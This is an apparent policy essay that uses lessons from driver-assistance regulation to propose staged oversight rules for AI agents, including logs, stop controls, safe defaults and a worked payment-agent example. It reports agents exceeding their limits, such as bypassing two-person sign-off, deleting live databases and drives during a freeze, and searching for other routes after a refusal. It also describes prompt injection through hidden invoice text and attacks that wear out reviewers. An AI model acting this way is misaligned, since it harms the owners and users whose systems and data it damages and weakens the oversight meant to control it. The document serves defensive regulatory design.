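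*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role, from operator to observer. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) mentions another scheme, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted directly from SAE's scale. Such scales would have the same loophole as Level 2 if developers could choose their own label. A company could call its customer an "approver" even if the customer examined nothing.

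Others stress the differences between cars and AI software. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser to NHTSA, draws lessons for AI but points out that a car can kill people, while a language model may produce nonsense. Agents narrow that gap because they act, though most of their mistakes still lead to the loss of money or data rather than lives. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) adapts SAE's levels to company software and cautions that the transfer "is not mechanical".

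Because of these differences, regulators shouldn't copy the numbers in driver-assistance rules into rules for AI agents. *Who Is in Control?*, a post on the EU discussion site Futurium, asks whether the three seconds' notice before an automatic lane change could guide oversight in finance or healthcare. It shouldn't, since most payments can wait and the notice is that short only because a car on a motorway can't. Cars are more useful as evidence of how people supervise machines and how regulators learn about that supervision.

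Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer draw the opposite lesson in *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI* (Washington Examiner, 2026). Congress failed to pass two bills on driverless cars in 2017, and more than 278,000 people died on American roads from 2018 to 2024. Frazier and Thierer accept that the bills wouldn't have prevented all those deaths, but they think excessive caution led to many of them and could do similar harm with AI. Their argument concerns cars that replace the driver, and it is much weaker for cars that a driver must supervise, since IIHS found that Level 2 systems did not reduce crashes. For agents, it counts against rules that would make useful products too slow to be worth using, such as requiring approval of every action. Requiring logs is consistent with their argument, because they want real-world results to decide policy and logs would record those results.

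### Logs and incident reports first

NHTSA's crash-reporting order was probably its most useful step on Level 2 cars, even though it didn't collect data on distance driven. A similar order would help even more with agents, because the public record of their failures is poorer. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 695 incidents from two public databases of AI failures. In 242 of them, the system was acting largely on its own. Neither database records how much autonomy the agent had, how many actions it took after the last human input, whether there was an approval step, whether anyone could undo the result, or who was harmed.

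A useful log would cover those points, along with what the person saw, how long they took and how many prompts they had already answered that day. It also has to record what the person authorised the agent to do. According to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), a bank may see what a shopping agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised. Incident reports need to come with totals, such as the number of actions taken, just as ITF wants crash reports to include the distance driven.

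Logs also create a privacy problem. The law firm Ashfords warns in *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* that they may reveal spending habits, business relationships or financial trouble, and could become an uncontrolled store of sensitive data. The EU avoided this problem with its driver-distraction cameras by keeping the data in the car, and now has little evidence on how well the cameras work. It would be better for companies to keep detailed logs for a limited time and send the regulator only incident reports and totals.

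Long logs are also hard to read. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) introduces a benchmark that tests whether monitoring software can find important choices an agent didn't point out to the user and cite the evidence for them.

A log doesn't prevent harm by itself. In an incident Wang and colleagues describe, someone used a routine-looking request to make a financial firm's agent export 45,000 customer records, and the log entry came after the data had left. Logging should come first because later rules depend on it, but safeguards against irreversible harm should not be delayed for that reason.

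### Keeping the click out of the law

UN Regulation 79 used a hand on the wheel as a proxy for attention. A click to approve an agent's action is an even weaker proxy, since a hand on the wheel at least helps the driver steer. Wang and colleagues note that an approval step can fail because the agent skips it, the designers leave it out for the one operation that matters, or the person approves everything.

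An agent can also inherit a person's authority. In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro, which had an engineer's access rights, bypassed the two-person sign-off for changes to live systems. It took a service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

Attackers may also exploit a required click. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Google DeepMind anticipates attacks that tire reviewers with prompts or show them harmless-looking summaries.

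Lawmakers have a good reason to require a human decision for a few kinds of action, because companies might otherwise take people out of important decisions altogether. But the law shouldn't accept a click as proof that somebody made a decision, even though a click is easy to check. It could require the prompt to show the consequence of the action, which cut unsafe approvals by more than half in the experiment with 80 volunteers. The prompt could also show whether the action can be undone, as *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests. And the law could provide that a click alone doesn't make the person who clicked liable.

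### A safe default when nobody answers

A Level 3 car stops if its driver doesn't respond. *Defining AI-Native Systems* (2026) applies a similar idea to software. It argues that a Level 4 car differs from a Level 3 car in its duty to reach a safe state with no human available, rather than in driving skill.

This lesson carries over to agents better than any other because it doesn't depend on measuring attention and because waiting is usually safe for an agent. If nobody answers an agent's request, the request should lapse.

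An agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable, so the agent needs a way to return to a stable state, which *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* treats as the equivalent of a minimal risk manoeuvre. That works only if the agent hasn't deleted what it needs to recover. For example, while clearing temporary files for one project, Google's Antigravity agent deleted an entire drive partition with a command that bypasses the recycle bin. Doing nothing can also be harmful, for instance if the agent is supposed to pay wages or block a cyberattack. Companies would therefore have to choose a default for each kind of task in advance.

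The agent must also be unable to bypass the default. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that agents look for other routes after a person refuses permission, and they could do the same when nobody answers. A typed instruction won't reliably prevent this. For example, Replit's coding agent deleted a company's live database during an explicit freeze on changes. Separate software has to enforce the default by withholding the permissions the agent would need to get around it.

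### Early dates, later tests and scheduled revision

The EU set compliance dates for both its driver-distraction warnings and the AI Act before the compliance tests were ready. It had to postpone only the AI Act's dates, and the Act describes the required function far less precisely than the distraction-warning rules do. Lawmakers should therefore set early dates for agents only when the required function is narrow, such as halting within a stated time after an order to stop.

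Companies could fairly complain that they have to design a product before they know the test. The law can reduce this risk with a simple interim requirement that takes effect if the test is late. Companies would then know the worst case, and a slow standards body couldn't delay the whole duty.

Agents change within weeks, so detailed rules about them will soon be out of date. American car rules show the danger of not updating such details. The requirement for a seat-belt reminder of four to eight seconds lasted for decades without evidence to support it. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Agile Regulation for Auto Safety and Innovation*, regulators have had to use measurements designed for side mirrors to judge the new technology that replaces them.

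Frequent revision has its own risks. The UN amended Regulation 171 before the first version had produced much evidence, and each review gives companies another chance to lobby for looser rules. A review clause should therefore specify the data that the regulator must publish before the rules are revised, and let companies drop a safeguard only when those data show that the replacement works. Basic duties, such as keeping a log, can stay in force while the details change.

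### Ratings ahead of the law

Euro NCAP rated driver-monitoring cameras before EU law required distraction warnings. A rating organisation could move even faster with agents because it needs no test track. It could give every product the same task, tell it to stop halfway through, compare its log with what it did, and count how often it prompted the user. Companies that buy agents for hundreds of employees might well look at the scores.

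It is less clear who would pay for the tests. Insurers fund IIHS because they pay for crashes. Nobody has such an obvious stake in agents' mistakes, though banks and business insurers may come to have one. A score could also go out of date the next time the agent is updated.

Developers may learn to pass a fixed set of tests, too. The ITF warns of this for automated cars and recommends that authorities keep updating and randomising the test scenarios. Ratings are a good way to develop tests for a later law, but they can't replace that law because a developer can ignore a bad score.

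### Testing oversight with real users

An article in The Parliament Magazine, written before the EU adopted the AI Act, opens with the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. It argues that the Act should require randomised trials of human oversight for high-risk uses, and that nobody should use an application in its existing form if overseers couldn't prevent its biases. The final Act doesn't require such trials.

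In a trial of this kind, researchers randomly assign people to different ways of overseeing a system and compare how many bad actions they stop. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new prompt raises the share of dangerous actions that people catch from 45 to 60 percent. By the usual statistical standards, it needs about 170 people for each version if each person sees one dangerous action. A large developer can afford that (Anthropic hired more than 1,000 testers), but a small firm that uses the agent can't.

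The choice of participants matters as much as their number. In the study of the seat-belt interlock, drivers of rental cars put up with a buzzer that owners later disabled. Research on AI oversight may have a similar weakness. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that most of this research is either conceptual or based on controlled studies, which mostly use artificial tasks and proxy measures.

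In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) suggest ways to test people during their ordinary work. An employer can plant known errors and give people who miss them a break, a change of task or retraining. It can also watch for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same. They acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance, that employers could use the data to judge staff, and that a measure may stop working once people aim for it.

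A full trial for every update would be impractical, since the product may change before the trial ends. But how well people catch errors seems to depend heavily on the prompt, the workload and their skill, which don't change with every new version. A regulator could require a new trial only when the developer redesigns the oversight screen, and require the developer to test people with small samples of planted errors between trials.

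### The three checks in December 2026

Approval prompts, stop controls, logs and escalation (the agent handing a decision or problem to a person) aren't equally ready for regulation:

| Feature | Harm on record | Valid test | Spread | A mandate now would be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval prompts | Yes, both from missing prompts and from careless approval | Partly; people caught 14 to 76 percent of bad actions, depending on the study and the prompt | Wide among coding agents, though some now default to automated review | Premature for every action, reasonable for a few irreversible ones |
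| Stop controls | Yes | Yes, for the control itself | Common, but users often regain control only from outside the product | Timely |
| Logs | Yes, since gaps in the records hide how oversight failed | Yes; compare the log with a known series of actions | Only 20 percent of surveyed developers kept even a basic record | Timely, and soon delayed |
| Escalation | Some | No | Uneven | Premature in its details |

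Wang and colleagues found 42 incidents in which an attempt to stop a system or hand control to a person failed. The safety researcher whose agent deleted her email couldn't stop it from her phone, and more than 200 messages were gone by the time she reached her computer and ended the process. A tester can check a stop control by ordering a halt during a long task and counting the actions that follow. This measures the function directly, so it is a better basis for a rule than any available test of attention.

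A stop control can't prevent harm that is over in seconds. In another 60 incidents, people could see the failure but had no real chance to stop it, and 54 of these involved highly autonomous systems. One coding agent deleted a company's live database and its backups in about nine seconds, less time than a driver gets to take over from a Level 3 system. The only protection against such fast harm is to limit beforehand what the agent can do.

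These counts come from public reports, which probably favour severe cases and miss failures that companies did not disclose. The search also missed some published incidents. The researchers sampled 280 of the 2,775 records they had set aside and found 23 more relevant incidents, which suggests that the set-aside records contain more than 200. The evidence establishes that harm occurs, but not how often.

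Escalation is the hardest of the four to specify. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes how Amazon's Bedrock Agents can return control to a person, who may change the action's details or add context before it goes ahead. A valid test would have to show that the agent asks at the right moments and that somebody competent answers in time. Until such a test exists, a rule can require a safe default and leave the rest unspecified.

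### The case for binding rules at once

Some people think regulating feature by feature is too slow. Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising agents erodes the skills supervision requires, and that agents are improving too fast for people to adapt. They address developers and employers, not legislators, but their argument strongly supports binding rules now. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that the amount to review compounds with the number of agents, and that people can be overloaded long before any particular failure reveals it. The lateness of China's standard for Level 2 cars also supports acting now.

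Developers can also update agents quickly, which makes some mistakes easier to correct. But an update can't reverse the way companies reorganise around agents. If a firm has let its accounts clerk go, a new version won't bring back the clerk's knowledge. This urgency justifies requiring logs, stop controls and safe defaults now, because they are ready, but it doesn't make approval of every action work any better.

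The banking trade body UK Finance took nearly the opposite view in its *Response to call for views* (2025). It wants regulators to explore how existing frameworks apply to agents rather than introduce new rules or guidance. That is sensible where existing rules fit, but payment law assumes that a person makes the decision.

### Automated review in place of approval

Palmer (2026), in *The red flag for AI?*, compares requiring human approval to Britain's Locomotives Act of 1865, which required a man with a red flag to walk 60 yards ahead of each self-propelled vehicle. Palmer, who runs cyber defence for a small island state, would instead rely on testing before release, live monitoring, circuit breakers that halt a misbehaving system, and review by a genuinely different AI model. People would still decide the small class of cases that seriously affect an individual.

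The evidence supports much of this, since Anthropic's automated reviewer caught far more of the clearly dangerous commands than its testers did. But such reviewers do much worse when users don't state their limits. Yan cites Michael and Roesner, who analyzed 21 proposals and five commercial agents and found that users often have to choose between repeated prompts and opaque automated review. A company can't easily judge what an opaque reviewer lets through.

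The comparison with the red flag is also a little unfair, because having people approve only irreversible actions, which seem to be rare, would hardly slow the agent. A law could accommodate both views by requiring an independent check on certain actions, by either a person or software. It would measure both in the same way, by the errors they catch and the good actions they block. Software could then replace the person for any kind of action on which it had done better.

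### A payment agent under three rules

*AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, from the British security think tank RUSI, describes a hypothetical very small business whose agent pays routine invoices below £1,000. A fraudster emails an invoice with hidden text instructing the agent to use new bank details, and the agent pays.

UK law offers two ways to get the money back, but neither clearly applies. The bank must refund an unauthorised payment, but it can argue that the owner consented in advance by giving the agent authority to pay. Since October 2024, payment firms have had to reimburse people tricked by a fraudster into sending money. The limit is £85,000, and the sending and receiving firms split the cost equally, according to the law firm Freshfields (2026). But those rules refer to deceiving a consumer, so they may not apply here, where the fraudster deceived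 software.

The UK government is still working on this. Its *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026) opened in July and, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), asks whether existing concepts of authentication, consent and liability still fit. Another firm, Pinsent Masons, thinks the authentication rules suit agents badly because they were designed for payments that humans initiate.

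In October, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) announced plans for a framework covering agents' identity and delegated authority (PYMNTS, *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance*, 2026). In November, it asked firms to consider whether to accept payments instructed by an agent at all (Albu, *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, 2026). Singapore's central bank wants banks to check an agent's identity, permissions and risk limits before the agent moves money (PYMNTS, *Your Bank’s AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip*, 2026).

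Suppose the firm pays 2,400 invoices a year and the agent takes five actions for each. In 120 cases the payee is new or the bank details have changed, and six of those are frauds of £900 each. The table compares three possible rules, using catch rates and decision times from the studies of people who supervise agents:

| | Approval of every action, now | No rule until a major loss | Staged rule |
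|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts a year | 12,000 | None required | 120 |
| Owner's time | 53 hours | None | About 1 hour |
| Frauds the owner stops | 0–1 | 0 | 3–5 |
| Loss from the others | £4,500–5,400 | £5,400 | £900–2,700 |

The figures are only illustrative and leave out any frauds the agent itself detects. The catch rates for approving every action come from busy programmers, and an owner who knows the suppliers might catch more. The rates for the staged rule come from volunteers who saw unsafe requests far more often than one time in 20, so an owner would probably catch fewer.

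A rule requiring approval of every action would be clear from the first day. The owner would also have a better claim to reimbursement, because the fraudster would have deceived a person. But most of the prompts would concern steps such as opening a file or matching an order, and the owner would get used to clicking through them, including the few that matter. Developers would have little reason to build a better check, just as carmakers gained little from cameras under Regulation 79.

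Waiting for a major loss avoids this burden and lets firms discover what agents do well, but the major loss may never come. If 10,000 firms each lost £5,400 a year, the total would be £54 million, but no single case would attract much attention. NHTSA at least had a reporting order while it waited. If a major loss occurred, legislators would have to act quickly and without data, and might well require approval of every action because that rule is easy to write.

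A staged rule could look like this:

| Date | Requirement |
|---|---|
| July 2027 | Providers log each payment, the source of the bank details and what the owner authorised. One control stops all further payments, and unanswered requests lapse. Providers report wrong payments along with the total number made. |
| January 2028 | Before paying a new payee or using changed details, the agent needs confirmation from a person or from software that has passed the regulator's test. If the test isn't ready, only a person may confirm. |
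| January 2029 | Large providers test the confirmation step on staff of small firms, with forged invoices planted among real ones. |
| January 2030 | The regulator publishes loss rates and trial results, then keeps, tightens or removes each requirement. |

From 2028 the owner would have to confirm about ten payments a month. The prompt could show the supplier's old and new payment details side by side, and the owner could ring the supplier on a number already on file. The call is a stronger check than any prompt because it doesn't rely on the invoice. The log would also record whether the owner had allowed the agent to accept new details, which is central to deciding whether the payment was authorised.

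The staged rule also has weaknesses. For the first six months, it would not stop a forged change of bank details. After that, the software would still have to recognise every change, and a fraudster could get around the rule by posing as a new supplier and sending a few harmless invoices first. The timetable also depends on a regulator writing a test within about a year, and the standards bodies for the AI Act took far longer.

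The rule also doesn't settle who pays for the frauds that get through. The equal split covers two payment firms but not the agent's developer, and Ashfords expects that each company in the chain may describe itself as a limited technical intermediary. Under an insurance model like Interface's, the owner would get a prompt refund while the insurer tried to recover the money from the companies. A contributor to The Payments Association's *The rise of agentic AI payments* compares the problem to a self-driving car crash and urges the industry to call for clear guidance on liability now. Legislators could provide that guidance before the first stage begins, because deciding who pays doesn't require testing anyone's attention.
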